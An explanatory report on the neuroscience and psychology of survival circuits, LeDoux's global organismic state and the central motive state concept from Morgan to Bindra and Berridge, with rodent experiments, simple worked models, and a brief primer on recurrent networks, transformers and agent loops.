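# Global organismic states and central motive states: how one survival need reorganizes a whole system, and whether machines can be so reorganized

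## Survival circuits, arousal and the kinds of network involved

A global organismic state is a condition in which a single matter of survival, such as a nearby predator or a shortage of food, takes over much of an animal's brain and body at once. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux introduced the term in *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* (2012), but the idea is older. Between the 1940s and the 1960s, the psychologists Clifford Morgan, Donald Hebb and Dalbir Bindra wrote about a central motive state, a brain state that disposes an animal toward one class of goals and responses. Both terms are meant to describe what happens when, for example, a rat notices a cat. The rat stops eating, its heart rate changes, it attends to little except the cat, and it remembers the episode afterwards. Whether anything comparable can happen in an artificial neural network depends a good deal on how the network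 is wired.

LeDoux's account starts from the survival circuit, a neural circuit that detects one kind of challenge or opportunity and controls the responses to it. He lists five functions as a minimum: defense against harm, maintenance of energy and nutrition, fluid balance, thermoregulation (the control of body temperature) and reproduction. These deliberately do not correspond to everyday emotion words. The list has no anger circuit, for example. In his scheme, an animal attacks prey with its feeding circuitry, rivals for a mate with its reproductive circuitry, and an assailant with its defense circuitry. The list is provisional, since he thinks defense and reproduction are each unlikely to have just one circuit.

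### A tone and a shock

Much of what researchers know about the defense circuit comes from a procedure most of them call fear conditioning. Gu, Piper and colleagues ran a typical version with rats in *A brainstem-central amygdala circuit underlies defensive responses to learned threats* (2019). On the first day, each rat spent half an hour in a chamber where nothing happened. On the second day, it heard a 30-second tone three times and received a mild electric shock through the floor during the last second of each tone. On the third day, it was put in a chamber with different lighting, flooring and smell, and heard the tone five more times without any shock. The rats froze. The researchers counted a rat as frozen if it stopped all movement except breathing and was not just resting or asleep.

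A stimulus that activates a survival circuit is called a trigger. Some triggers are innate. For example, chemicals in the odor of a cat or fox can set off a rat's defenses without any training. Other triggers are learned, such as a tone that sets off these defenses only after it has been paired with a shock.

The learning takes place largely in the amygdala, a group of nuclei deep in the brain's temporal lobe. Signals about the tone arrive at its lateral nucleus, where they at first excite the neurons only weakly, according to *Coming to terms with fear* (LeDoux, 2014). During training, the shock strongly excites the same neurons at the same time as the tone, which strengthens the synapses that carry signals about the tone. Afterwards, the tone alone excites the lateral nucleus enough for activity to spread to the central nucleus, a major output of the amygdala. The central nucleus sends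 signals to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region whose outputs to motor areas cause the freezing.

Freezing is innate, so the rat has to learn when to freeze but not how. Its reaction to the shock itself is different: it jumps and runs. Freezing is one of several defenses and occurs mainly in confined spaces with no way out. Ge, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a sequence of two tones to study how mice shift between freezing and flight as a threat comes nearer, in *A corticostriatal circuit mediates the switching of defensive responses*.

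This example needs some caution because nearly all of the work on it is done in a small box. *Ecological analysis of Pavlovian fear conditioning in rats* found no conditioning to the tone when rats received a tone and a shock in a more natural setting. Other rats that received the same kind of shock in a standard chamber did freeze to the tone the next day, so the type of shock does not explain the result. The procedure is good evidence about how the circuit works once a sound has become a trigger, but weaker evidence that rats outside laboratories learn about danger from sounds in this way.

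### Hormones, neuromodulators and arousal

The central nucleus also acts on the rest of the body. Davis (1992), in *The Role of the Amygdala in Fear and Anxiety*, matched different projections to different bodily signs. One runs to the lateral hypothalamus and appears to help activate the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for exertion. Another reaches the vagus nerve's motor nucleus, through which it may affect several organs. Further connections lead the adrenal glands to release adrenaline and cortisol (in rats, mainly the related hormone corticosterone). Hormones act more slowly than signals between neurons, and LeDoux points out that this can prolong the whole condition.

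Inside the brain, the central nucleus excites groups of neurons that release neuromodulators, chemicals that change how readily many neurons respond. An ordinary transmitter, by contrast, carries a specific message from one neuron to the next. Noradrenaline is the best-studied neuromodulator in this setting, and much of it comes from a small brainstem nucleus, the locus coeruleus. When Gu and colleagues gave rats propranolol, a drug that blocks one family of noradrenaline receptors, before the test on the third day, the rats froze less to the tone. A day later, with the drug gone, they froze about as much as untreated rats, so the drug had reduced the response without impairing the memory. The team then used engineered receptors to decrease or increase activity in the locus coeruleus, and freezing fell or rose with it. Freezing changed in the same way when they targeted only the locus coeruleus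 nerve endings in the central amygdala.

That last result fits a loop that LeDoux described in 2012. A threat activates the survival circuit, which triggers the release of neuromodulators, and these make the circuit and the sensory areas that feed it more responsive to the threat. The wider effect is generalized arousal, a raised readiness of brain and body that is not specific to one need. A rat is aroused in this sense both when it is about to mate and when it smells a fox. LeDoux leaves open whether some part of arousal is specific to each survival circuit.

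### Eating stops

Campese, Gonzaga and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of instrumental responding by a conditioned threat stimulus*, measured how a threat interferes with feeding. They trained rats to lick a spout for sugar water, gave them three pairings of tone and shock in a different chamber, and later played the tone while the rats were licking. Their measure was the suppression ratio:

licks during the tone ÷ (licks during the tone + licks in the same length of time just before it)

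A ratio of 0.5 means the tone made no difference, and 0 means licking stopped completely. After training, the researchers destroyed the lateral nucleus in some rats and the central nucleus in others. Both kinds of damage weakened the suppression of licking and reduced freezing.

These rats always had food in their home cages, so they were not giving up much. Miralpeix, Eraso‐Pichot and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic POMC Neurons Gate the Fear‐Feeding Trade‐Off*, sharpened the conflict by using mice that had not eaten for 24 hours. The tone began when a mouse took its first bite. Mice that had earlier received shocks with the tone took longer to resume eating than mice without that training, and they had more corticosterone in their blood. The mice that stayed still longest tended to have the most corticosterone.

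Some of the lost feeding may be a result of freezing rather than of the defense circuit suppressing hunger, since a motionless mouse cannot eat. In this experiment, the loss of feeding occurred mainly in the first two minutes of the tone, and the immobility occurred in the first three. LeDoux treats the loss of feeding as active suppression and points to connections from the central amygdala to the hypothalamic region that controls feeding, though in 2012 the exact target was still unknown.

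The tone's effects as an incentive, a stimulus that motivates approach or avoidance, are better evidence that it does more than stop the animal. A hungry rat pressing a bar for food presses faster when it hears a tone that signals food. A signal for water speeds it up less, and a signal for shock slows it down. Yet a tone that signals shock also makes rats work faster at a task in which they run between two compartments to put off shocks, which stillness cannot explain. Kim, Farb and colleagues (2022), in *General and Specific Aversive Modulation of Active Avoidance Require Central Amygdala*, found that this speeding up depends on the central nucleus, which freezing also requires.

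Researchers long called this circuitry the fear circuit. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) explains that he dropped the phrase because people took it to mean that the amygdala produces the conscious feeling of fear. He notes that threats shown too briefly for a person to notice still activate the amygdala and cause bodily responses, even though the person reports no fear. He therefore writes of a "defensive survival circuit" and keeps the word "fear" for the feeling, which he attributes to cognitive circuits in the cortex. The proposal remains contested. In Scientific American's *On the Nature of Fear*, experts define the word differently, and the old phrase still appears in review titles such as *Fear Circuits in Panic Disorder*.

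### Networks, tokens and loops

A basic difference between artificial neural networks is whether activity can feed back on itself, roughly as it does in the loop between arousal and the amygdala. These networks consist of simple units that add up numbers from other units and pass on a result. Each connection has a weight, set by training, that determines how much one unit affects another.

In a feedforward network, signals pass from input to output with no path back. A network that labels photographs as cats or dogs can work this way. It takes in pixel values and produces a label, and one photograph doesn't affect how it labels the next.

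In a recurrent network, present activity depends on the network's own earlier activity. The smallest example is a single unit whose value at each step is nine tenths of its previous value plus any new input:

h(t) = 0.9 × h(t − 1) + x(t)

Here h is the unit's value and x is the input. Suppose the unit starts at zero and receives one input of size 1 and then nothing. Its value is 0.9 one step later and still about 0.35 after ten steps. If the factor were 1 instead of 0.9, the value would never fade.

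A language model processes text in units called tokens, each usually a word or part of one, so "freezing" might be split into "freez" and "ing". Most current language models are transformers, networks in which the computation at one token can draw on information from other tokens, in proportions that depend on their content. In the sentence "The rat froze because it heard the tone", the computation at "it" can draw heavily on "rat".

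A forward pass is one computation through the network from input to output. A language model usually produces one token per pass and adds it to the input for the next pass, so a 200-token reply takes about 200 passes.

To avoid repeating the work on earlier text at every pass, the program that runs the model stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache. When the transformer processes the 501st token, for instance, it reads the stored results for the first 500 and computes new ones only for the 501st.

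An agent loop is a program that repeatedly calls a model, carries out the action the model selects and feeds the result back to it. If the task is to repair software, the model might produce a command to run the tests. The program runs them, adds any error message to the model's input and calls the model again. The model's weights normally stay fixed throughout, so anything carried from one step to the next must be stored in the text, the cache or files that the program keeps.

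### One response, or a state?

An engineer could build a toy robot that stops whenever its microphone picks up a certain tone, and nobody would say the robot was in a defensive state. The rat does much more than stop, but a separate pathway from the amygdala might produce each of its responses, so the number of responses doesn't by itself show that the rat is in such a state.

Some evidence favors separate responses over a single global state. *Different types of fear-conditioned behaviour mediated by separate nuclei within amygdala* reports that rats with damage to the central nucleus showed less suppression of their behavior by a threat signal but could still choose actions that avoided it. Rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala, which includes the lateral nucleus, showed the opposite pattern. The split may be less clean than this, because Campese and colleagues later found that damage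 to the lateral nucleus does weaken suppression. They suspect that differences in experimental design explain such conflicts. Similarly, a cue previously paired with food can make a well-fed rat eat, but the review *Food cue reactivity* reports that the effect is usually specific to the food used in training rather than a general increase in hunger.

Other results suggest that the responses have something in common. When Miralpeix and colleagues silenced one group of hypothalamic neurons, the mice returned to their food sooner and spent less time immobile. However, there were only five animals per group, and the two measures overlap for the reason already given. A tone that signals shock has opposite effects on rats' working for food and on their avoiding shock. This is harder to explain by a fixed list of movements, since the tone's effect depends on what the rat is trying to achieve.

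According to LeDoux, the local circuit makes the rat freeze quickly, before the body-wide state has developed, so he does not claim that the state causes the freezing. He also regards it as unresolved whether the state affects behavior beyond the effects of its parts. This raises the question of what it adds to say that the rat is in a state.

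## The central motive state from Morgan to Bindra

A rat may ignore a pellet of dry laboratory food at noon and eat it greedily the next morning. Since the pellet is the same, the difference must lie in the rat. In *The elusive concept of sexual motivation*, Ventura-Aquino and Ågmo (2023) use a similar case to explain the purpose of the term "motivation". They treat motivation as an intervening variable, a quantity that can't be observed directly but helps explain why an animal responds strongly to a stimulus on one occasion and weakly on another.

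The reverse also occurs, with different stimuli and movements serving the same goal. To reach food, a hungry rat will run down an alley, press a bar or cross an electrified grid. Many separate reflexes could produce all this behavior, but then it would be a coincidence that they all weaken once the rat has eaten. The basic argument for positing a single state on which they all depend is that it would explain why they weaken together.

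Young and Brown, in *Drives*, describe an experiment by Frank Beach that follows this pattern. Beach timed male rats as they ran down a runway to a sexually receptive female. After he castrated them, they gradually stopped mating and ran more and more slowly, until many never left the starting box. He then gave the inactive rats testosterone every day, and both the mating and the running recovered. A receptive female was at the end of the runway throughout, so the change was in how the rats responded to her.

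### Morgan's definition

Clifford Morgan called this kind of condition the central motive state. In the definition Ventura-Aquino and Ågmo quote, the state determines an animal's general activity, its specific behavior and its "readiness to perceive and react to stimulus situations in particular ways". A hungry rat might therefore move around more, make chewing movements and notice the smell of food before anything else.

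Ventura-Aquino and Ågmo regard the readiness as the core of the idea and suggest several places where it could arise. The senses might process the smell of food more efficiently, the circuits for movement might already be partly active, or the brain might become better at turning the smell into an organized action. Morgan's definition is compatible with any of these.

The word "central" places the state in the brain and spinal cord. An older view located hunger and thirst in sensations from the stomach and mouth. Stellar proposed in *The physiology of motivation* (1954) that the amount of motivated behavior depends on activity in certain excitatory centers of the hypothalamus. Brown's *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961) also discusses the hypothalamus as the location of the central motive state. More recent work supports part of this. In male rats, the motivation to approach a female depends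 on androgen receptors in the medial preoptic area, a region at the front of the hypothalamus. But Ventura-Aquino and Ågmo think the full expression of sexual behavior requires a network extending through much of the brain and spinal cord.

Later accounts commonly credit Morgan with one more property, persistence, meaning that the state continues for a while without further support from whatever started it. The definition above does not include persistence, but Dalbir Bindra made it explicit. In a definition that appears in *The dark side of emotion*, he called motivation a rough label for the "relatively persisting states" that make an animal begin and keep up actions toward particular goals.

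### Hebb's reversal

Donald Hebb is often listed with Morgan as a developer of the central motive state, but he was working on a different problem. Before about 1930, psychologists generally assumed that nerve cells were inert until stimulated. On that view, an animal needs a source of power before it will do anything, and drives supplied it. Robert Woodworth had borrowed the word "drive" in 1918 from mechanics, where it meant the energy that makes a machine run.

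The growing list of drives was a problem. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, remarks that it is hard to avoid listing at least five (hunger, thirst, pain, maternal and sex drives), and that plenty of behavior fits none of these. For example, a young chimpanzee that knows and welcomes two attendants is terrified when one of them puts on the other's coat, even though it isn't hungry and nobody has ever hurt it in that situation.

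Hebb at first explained motivation without drives. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), he argued that even in a rat, processes within the brain help control behavior, along with what the animal senses at that moment. He credited Morgan with seeing that "mental" variables return to psychology however often psychologists throw them out. In 1955, Hebb summarized his earlier position as the claim that any organized process in the brain is already a motivated one. Nerve cells are active by nature, he reasoned, so nothing has to switch behavior on, and a theory of motivation only has to explain the direction behavior takes.

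His favorite evidence was an experiment in a city school, where about 600 pupils aged 6 to 15 suddenly learned that they no longer had to do any work. Pupils who disturbed others would be sent out to play, and those who behaved well would be allowed to do more work. Within a day or two, all the pupils found that they preferred working, up to a point.

A second experiment changed Hebb's mind. William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott paid college students $20 a day, far more than they could earn elsewhere, to do nothing and to see, hear and touch as little as possible. The students were well motivated for perhaps four to eight hours and then became increasingly unhappy. Some repeatedly asked to hear a recorded talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol. The students also reported that after four or five hours they could no longer follow a connected train of thought. Hebb reasoned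 that if organized brain activity supplied its own motivation, it should have continued for as long as the students had food and comfort.

Recent work on the brain stem offered Hebb a way out. Signals from the senses reach the cortex by two routes. The direct route is fast and carries specific information. The other runs through a network in the brain stem that mixes the signals and spreads them widely across the cortex. These mixed signals no longer carry specific information, but the cortex needs them to use the information that arrives by the direct route. Hebb therefore distinguished two functions of any stimulus. Its cue function guides behavior, and its arousal function keeps the brain alert enough for that guidance to work.

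He then equated arousal with "a general drive state" and compared it to an engine without steering gear. This reversed his earlier view, as he says in the paper. He also thought that more arousal helps behavior only up to a point. In a study of people who faced fires and floods, 12 to 25 percent responded intelligently and three quarters or more showed clearly impaired behavior, so severe danger does not always organize what people do.

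The term "central motive state" does not appear in Hebb's 1955 paper, and his idea is nearly the opposite of Morgan's. Morgan's state makes an animal ready for particular things, whereas Hebb's is the same whether hunger, pain or sex has raised it, which makes it closer to what this report has called generalized arousal. Hebb held this view tentatively and expected researchers to find eventually that arousal differs in kind as well as in amount, which would bring the two ideas closer together.

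### Why a general drive cannot choose

Clark Hull had already put a general drive into a formula, which *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* sets out in this form:

tendency to respond = habit strength × drive

Suppose a rat's habit of going left to food has a strength of 0.6 and its habit of going right to water a strength of 0.3 (the numbers are invented). With a drive of 1, the tendencies are 0.6 and 0.3. If thirst doubles the drive, they become 1.2 and 0.6. The rat is more vigorous but still goes to the food, because multiplying both tendencies by the same number doesn't change which is stronger.

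Hull saw the problem and added specific drive stimuli, internal signals such as those from a dry mouth, which strengthen only the responses that serve the need in question. But these stimuli then determine which responses are strengthened, so it is less clear what the general drive contributes. According to Oxford University Press' textbook summary, *Chapter 9 Summary*, experiments did not support the idea that drive raises activity generally. Hunger and thirst seem instead to select the kinds of behavior that deal with them.

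Hull and others also thought of drives as unpleasant and of reward as relief from them. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, collects evidence that relief alone is a weak reward. In some studies, hungry rats never learned to press a bar that delivered nutrients straight into the stomach, though they did learn when each delivery came with a taste of saccharin. Rats walked slowly to a place where they expected milk through a stomach tube and ran to a place where they could drink it. Dogs that received their full daily calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese.

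In the 1960s, researchers found that passing current through an electrode in a rat's brain, usually in the lateral hypothalamus, could make the rat start to eat, drink or mate. The same rats also worked to switch the current on. This was strange, because if hunger is unpleasant and reward is the reduction of hunger, a rat should avoid an electrode that makes it want to eat.

The drive-reduction view has not disappeared. In recent experiments, stimulating certain hypothalamic neurons made mice drink, and the mice worked to turn the stimulation off. The researchers concluded that thirst is essentially unpleasant. Berridge suspects that the stimulation may have been unnaturally strong. He points to a similar case with neurons that promote eating. One team found that mice avoided a flavor they had tasted while these neurons were active, but another found that mice would work to activate them.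 Severe hunger can certainly be unpleasant, but the evidence is against the idea that it motivates mainly by being unpleasant.

### Bindra combines need and incentive

Hebb thanked Bindra, a colleague at McGill University, for discussions that went into the 1955 paper. Bindra later moved the theory away from a general drive and toward incentives. In his 1969 paper on emotion and motivation, he observed that psychologists usually think of emotions as starting outside the animal and motivation as starting inside it. He thought this was a mistake, because both depend on internal conditions and outside stimuli. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* contains his central claim, that a central motive state "arises from an interaction of physiological state and incentive stimuli".

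In Bindra's scheme, a rat that has not eaten since yesterday has a bodily condition, but it does not enter the central motive state, or at least not fully, until it encounters food or something that predicts food. Fear works the same way, with a predator as the stimulus. Bindra could therefore explain hunger, which people usually call a drive, and fear, which they usually call an emotion, in the same way. This is one reason the tradition was useful to LeDoux.

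*How adaptive behavior is produced* (Bindra, 1978) explains how the central motive state would affect behavior. On his account, an animal first learns that certain sights and sounds go together with food. These then acquire motivational properties, which strengthen the animal's perceptual representation of them, and a stronger representation is more likely to activate the actions connected with it. The animal puts together each response from what it perceives at the time, rather than using a stored one. That would explain how a rat that has learned to run to food can also swim to it, since it learned where the food is.

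Later authors have not always kept to Bindra's definition. *Sex, Drugs, and the Medial Amygdala* treats the incentive and the central motive state as separate components of motivation, and describes the state as hormonal and neural processes inside the animal. If the incentive helps produce the state, removing the incentive should weaken it, whereas a purely internal state should remain but have nothing to act on.

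### Need times cue, or need plus cue?

Need and cue could combine in different ways, the simplest being multiplication and addition. Invented numbers can show the difference. Let need run from 0 (completely full) to 1 (starving), and the cue from 0 (no sign of food) to 1 (food in the mouth).

| Situation | Need | Cue | Need × cue | Need + cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry rat, food cue | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.7 |
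| Hungry rat, no food cue | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Full rat, food cue | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Full rat, no food cue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under multiplication, a full rat should not respond to a food cue at all. Addition does better on this test, because a food cue can make a full rat eat. Berridge adds that this happens if the rat has previously eaten with the cue present while hungry.

The second row favors multiplication. Under addition, a hungry rat with no sign of food should be slightly more motivated than a full rat that hears a food cue. But Berridge finds little evidence that need does much by itself. Rats do not usually eat more in a place where they have often been hungry, and a place where they have often been thirsty does not change their behavior. A cue for water, however, makes a thirsty rat intensely active, as if it were searching. Under addition, a food cue adds 0.8 whether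 the rat is hungry or full, while under multiplication it adds 0.72 for the hungry rat and nothing for the full one. Hunger clearly affects how strongly a rat reacts to food, which is also evidence for multiplication.

A small change to the multiplicative rule fits all four rows:

motivation = (0.2 + need) × cue

The hungry rat with a cue now scores 0.88 and the full rat with a cue scores 0.16. Without a cue, both score 0. The added 0.2 could stand for whatever makes food attractive to an animal that doesn't need it, such as taste. But anyone who can choose the constant after seeing the results can match almost any amount of eating by a full rat, so the constant has to come from a separate measurement, such as how much of a sweet, calorie-free liquid rats will drink.

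Sołtysik (1975) disputed the idea that food cues increase motivation for food. In *Post-consummatory arousal of drive as a mechanism of incentive motivation*, he reviewed the experiments and found little or no support for the claim that a signal for food strengthens responses that already earn that same food. He proposed that the signal inhibits the drive and that the drive increases after the signal ends. But in the later experiments that Berridge describes, rats' efforts to obtain a reward peaked while the cue was present and declined within about a minute after it stopped. This timing is hard to reconcile with Sołtysik's proposal, although the cues may work differently when food is arriving during the test.

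### A lever that predicts salt

Frederick Toates extended Bindra's account in the 1980s. Researchers already knew that a bodily need changes how pleasant a reward is. Water, for example, tastes better to someone who is thirsty. Toates suggested that need affects learned cues in the same way, so a sound that predicts water would also become more attractive during thirst. Kent Berridge calls the combined account the Bindra-Toates rules. He uses it to explain incentive salience, the quality that makes a cue grab an animal's attention and prompts the animal to approach it.

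Berridge describes the most striking test, which involves salt. Whenever a metal lever came through a slot in the wall, a tube implanted in each rat's mouth delivered water about three times as salty as the ocean. The rats gaped and shook their heads at the taste, and they soon shrank from the lever itself.

The researchers then used drugs to make the rats lose sodium overnight. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been short of it before. When the lever next appeared, they jumped on it, nibbled it and licked it as eagerly as if it had predicted sugar water. They did this before they had tasted the salt water again, so they could not have learned from experience that it now tasted good. Encountering the lever also activated neurons in several regions that contain dopamine neurons or receive input from them, including the nucleus accumbens.

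Plain multiplication cannot produce this result. If the lever has a value of −0.8, multiplying it by any positive amount of need leaves it negative, and a greater need makes it more repellent. Addition can turn −0.8 into a positive number, but unless the need applies only to salt it would make every other cue more attractive by the same amount. A better rule has two parts:

value of the cue = strength of the learned link × present value of what it predicts

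If the link between lever and salt has a strength of 0.9 and salt has a value of −0.8 before the rats lose sodium, the lever has a value of −0.72. After the loss, the value of salt rises to 0.7 and the lever's value therefore rises to 0.63. The rats need no further training because the link itself does not change. This is much closer to Morgan's readiness to react "in particular ways" than to Hebb's engine, because the need changes the value of one particular cue.

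A new need can change one kind of behavior immediately and leave another unchanged, so it may not reorganize the whole animal at once. According to the textbook summary from Oxford University Press, hunger or thirst changes what an animal will work for only after it has had a chance to learn how valuable the reward is in that condition. Berridge reconciles this with the salt experiment by distinguishing two processes. A cue can become attractive as soon as the need arises, but a plan that depends on remembering how good the outcome is will not change until the animal tastes the outcome again. He adds that people who become short of salt for the first time sometimes feel slightly ill without craving it, at least until they come across salt or something that reminds them of it.

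How long a central motive state persists also depends on how it is defined. In another experiment, researchers injected amphetamine into rats' nucleus accumbens, which kept dopamine high for about an hour. The rats' efforts rose steeply when a reward cue came on and fell again after it ended, but their brains stayed sensitive to cues throughout. If a central motive state requires both a need and an incentive, as Bindra held in 1969, it came and went several times in that hour, whereas if it is the internal readiness alone, it lasted the whole time.

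### Are drives circular, and is each one a single thing?

Critics had a more basic complaint, that drives explain nothing. A rat was said to eat because it was hungry, and the evidence that it was hungry was that it ate. Young and Brown report that Robert Bolles, who reviewed the drive theories in 1958, concluded that people use the concept when they don't know enough about the stimulus. Edwin Guthrie had similarly argued that a full bladder produces a persistent stimulus, and that calling it a drive adds nothing.

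Epstein (1978), in *Reinforcement, explanation, and B. F. Skinner*, made this sort of criticism of Bindra. Skinner had explained behavior by observable past and present events, without hypothetical constructs. Epstein called Bindra's theory "more philosophy than science" because knowledge of the brain at the time did not support it. He also noted that nobody could have arrived at the theory without first observing regular relations between events and behavior, so he thought those relations were what mattered.

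This circularity can be avoided. Brown discusses ways of defining an intervening variable independently of the behavior it explains, for example by the conditions that come before it. An experimenter can define hunger as hours without food and then predict how much a rat will eat. An experimenter can also infer hunger from one kind of behavior and use it to predict another. Ventura-Aquino and Ågmo describe the greatest effort an animal will make for food as the standard measure of hunger. Experimenters typically measure this effort with a schedule in which each portion requires more work than the last. If the point at which a rat gives up predicts how it will react to a food cue, explaining that reaction by hunger isn't circular.

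Another argument for a central state is that it simplifies the theory. Suppose three conditions affect hunger (hours without food, a hormone injection and a cold room) and researchers measure three results (food eaten, bar presses and running speed). A theory that connects every condition directly to every result needs 3 × 3 = 9 connections. A theory in which all the conditions act through one state needs 3 + 3 = 6. With ten conditions and ten results, the numbers are 100 and 20.

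The theory with one state is simpler, but experiments could prove it wrong. If a day without food and a certain dose of the hormone make rats eat the same amount, the theory implies that both produced the same level of hunger, so the rats should also press the bar equally often and run equally fast. A theory with a separate connection from each cause to each behavior would allow any combination of results.

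Hunger fails this kind of test. Hebb cites an experiment by Neal Miller and two colleagues in which rats with damage to the hypothalamus ate more but were less hungry by other measures. He uses it to argue against Stellar's idea that the centers controlling eating also motivate it. Sexual motivation also has separable parts. According to Ventura-Aquino and Ågmo, damage to the preoptic area stops male rats from approaching females or copulating, but only slightly affects the erections that a female's odor produces. The objection that drives are not unitary, which many associate with the ethologist Robert Hinde, is therefore correct if a drive is supposed to be a single quantity that rises and falls.

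A central motive state could have several components that usually change together, and Morgan's definition already has three parts. But each extra component adds connections to the theory. With two components between three conditions and three results, a theory needs up to 12 connections, more than the nine needed to link the conditions and results directly. With ten conditions and ten results, it needs up to 40 instead of 100. So a state with a few components can still be useful if it accounts for many effects. Morgan and Bindra could only infer the components from behavior, but researchers can now look for them in brain recordings.

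## LeDoux's global organismic state

Morgan and Bindra started from behavior and looked for an internal state that might explain it. LeDoux instead started from a circuit that accounts for a rat's freezing and asked what else happens in the animal when that circuit becomes active. In 2012, he wrote that several processes together establish a state in which brain resources are "coordinated and monopolized" for coping with a challenge or benefiting from an opportunity. Both danger and finding a mate can therefore lead to such a state.

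### Three ingredients

The state combines activity in one particular survival circuit, activity in more general motivational systems, and generalized arousal.

The survival circuit's role depends on what the animal has detected. A predator's odor and a tone paired with shock both trigger a rat's defenses, but along different routes. Signals about the odor reach the midbrain through the medial amygdala and the hypothalamus, while signals about the tone pass through the lateral and central nuclei of the amygdala. Danger usually produces an immediate response, but hunger often can't, because there may be no food within reach. The circuit then mainly changes processing elsewhere in the brain so that the animal looks for food.

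General motivational systems keep the search going. Much of the research on them concerns the nucleus accumbens, where dopamine seems to make behavior more vigorous and incentive processing seems to direct it toward a goal. Many researchers had come to regard this as a single all-purpose mechanism. LeDoux accepts that it is partly general, but points out that the hypothalamic circuits for feeding influence the accumbens, and that the accumbens processes attractive and aversive stimuli separately at the cellular and molecular levels. He leaves open whether it also separates two attractive stimuli, such as food and sex.

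Generalized arousal comes from noradrenaline, dopamine, serotonin, acetylcholine and other neuromodulators. These spread through much of the brain but act most strongly on neurons that are already processing information, which may be how a general signal has a specific effect. For example, extra noradrenaline will mostly strengthen the activity of whichever neurons are already excited, whether by the smell of a fox or the smell of food. By 2022, LeDoux also held that the active survival circuit tailors some of the arousal to the situation, a possibility he had earlier left open.

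In 2014, LeDoux described the global organismic state of an animal under threat as multidimensional, with some components more active than others depending on the conditions. Two rats could both be in a defensive state even if one has a racing heart and the other mainly shows heightened attention.

### Effects on attention, memory and rival needs

An animal in a global organismic state becomes especially sensitive to anything related to the survival need. It retrieves relevant memories and more readily performs actions that have helped before. A rat that has learned to avoid shocks by running to another compartment when a warning tone sounds would notice the tone quickly, recall what it has learned about it and run sooner.

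The animal also learns from the episode. The survival circuit stores an implicit memory, which changes how the animal responds later, while the hippocampus and related areas of cortex form an explicit memory of what happened. Studies of people with brain damage show that either kind of memory can form without the other. LeDoux describes patients with hippocampal damage who reacted to a stimulus that had come before something unpleasant but did not remember the training. Patients with amygdala damage remembered the training but did not develop the reaction.

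An animal can also learn new behavior from the triggers themselves. A hungry rat will learn to press a bar if its only reward is a tone that has accompanied food. Rats will also learn a new response if it only ends a tone that has accompanied shocks. LeDoux uses such results to argue that one stimulus can activate a survival circuit, motivate actions the animal already knows and reinforce new ones.

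Threats also suppress other activities, including eating, which is the best-studied case, drinking and sex. For example, the parts of the medial amygdala that process threatening odors can suppress mating through their connections to reproductive circuits in the hypothalamus.

"Monopolized" is a strong word, because other survival needs still compete with defense. Fighting and fleeing use up energy, and eventually the need to replace it outweighs the need to stay alert near home. An animal often has to enter danger to find food or water, so it must weigh the risk of injury against the risk of starving. LeDoux noted in 2012 that most researchers assumed survival circuits interact, but hardly any had studied how.

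The evidence for these effects also came mostly from separate experiments, each covering one or two of them, and nobody had recorded the whole state in one animal. LeDoux wrote that the state's exact nature was poorly understood, partly because of the available methods. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, can cover the whole brain but cannot distinguish individual cells or small circuits. He wanted techniques that would measure activity throughout the brain and body at the same time. The global organismic state was therefore a proposal about how known effects fit together, and parts of it still needed testing.

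### A loop that runs on the threat

Neuromodulators and the survival circuit strengthen each other, as described earlier. In LeDoux's account, this loop depends on external stimuli continuing to activate the circuit.

A small calculation shows why the external stimulus matters. LeDoux gives no equation, and the numbers here are invented, but he does write that modulators regulate neural activity rather than start it, which suggests multiplication:

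circuit activity = stimulus × (1 + 0.5 × modulator level)

Suppose the modulator level at each step equals the circuit's activity one step earlier, and a tone of strength 1 begins when the level is zero. The circuit's activity starts at 1, rises to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2, so the loop nearly doubles the response. When the tone stops, the stimulus is 0, so the activity drops to 0 immediately, however high the modulator level is.

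Hormones act more slowly, so their effects can outlast the tone. Cortisol, for instance, passes from the blood into the brain and binds to receptors in several areas. Suppose hormones hold the modulator level at 2 for some time after the tone has stopped. The defense circuit is still inactive, but a faint sound of strength 0.5 now produces an activity of 0.5 × 2 = 1, as much as the full tone produced at the start. The animal therefore remains easier to alarm.

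LeDoux does not specify whether hormones prolong the circuit's activity or only this heightened sensitivity. Either way, his global organismic state can persist after the trigger has gone, but unlike Bindra, he does not include persistence in the definition.

Other kinds of input could also keep the circuit active. Signals from the body feed back to the brain and add to the arousal, so a pounding heart may have some effect after the tone has ended. LeDoux (2015) observes in *Feelings* that people can also activate the defensive state by thinking themselves into fear. If so, remembering a threat can activate the state when no threat is present, at least in people.

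On LeDoux's account, an incentive leads the animal to a goal, and the episode is essentially over when the animal has completed the appropriate final act and has eaten, drunk, mated or reached safety. The loop has little to do with how he describes this ending.

When the state ends can depend on whether we judge by the loop or by the goal. Suppose a rat in a closed chamber hears a tone for 30 seconds. Once the tone stops, the circuit has lost its input and the state should begin to fade. But the rat is still in the chamber and has not reached safety, so judged by the goal, the state isn't over. An experimenter who wants to measure how long such a state lasts therefore has to choose which event marks its normal end.

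### Is the circuit part of the state?

LeDoux's wording allows the global organismic state to be read either as purely an output of the survival circuit or as including the circuit's own continuing activity. On the second reading, the state cannot end before that activity stops.

LeDoux sometimes describes the global organismic state as including the survival circuit's activity and sometimes as resulting from it. In 2012 he defines the state as the overall result of activity that includes the circuit's own, which makes the state sound like an output, but he adds that such states contain components specific to the survival circuit. In 2014 he writes that the responses to a threat collectively make up the state, and he counts changes in transmission within circuits among those responses. In the 2015 essay he first includes the activity of survival circuits in the state, then later describes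 the state as the brain's collective response to the activation of those circuits.

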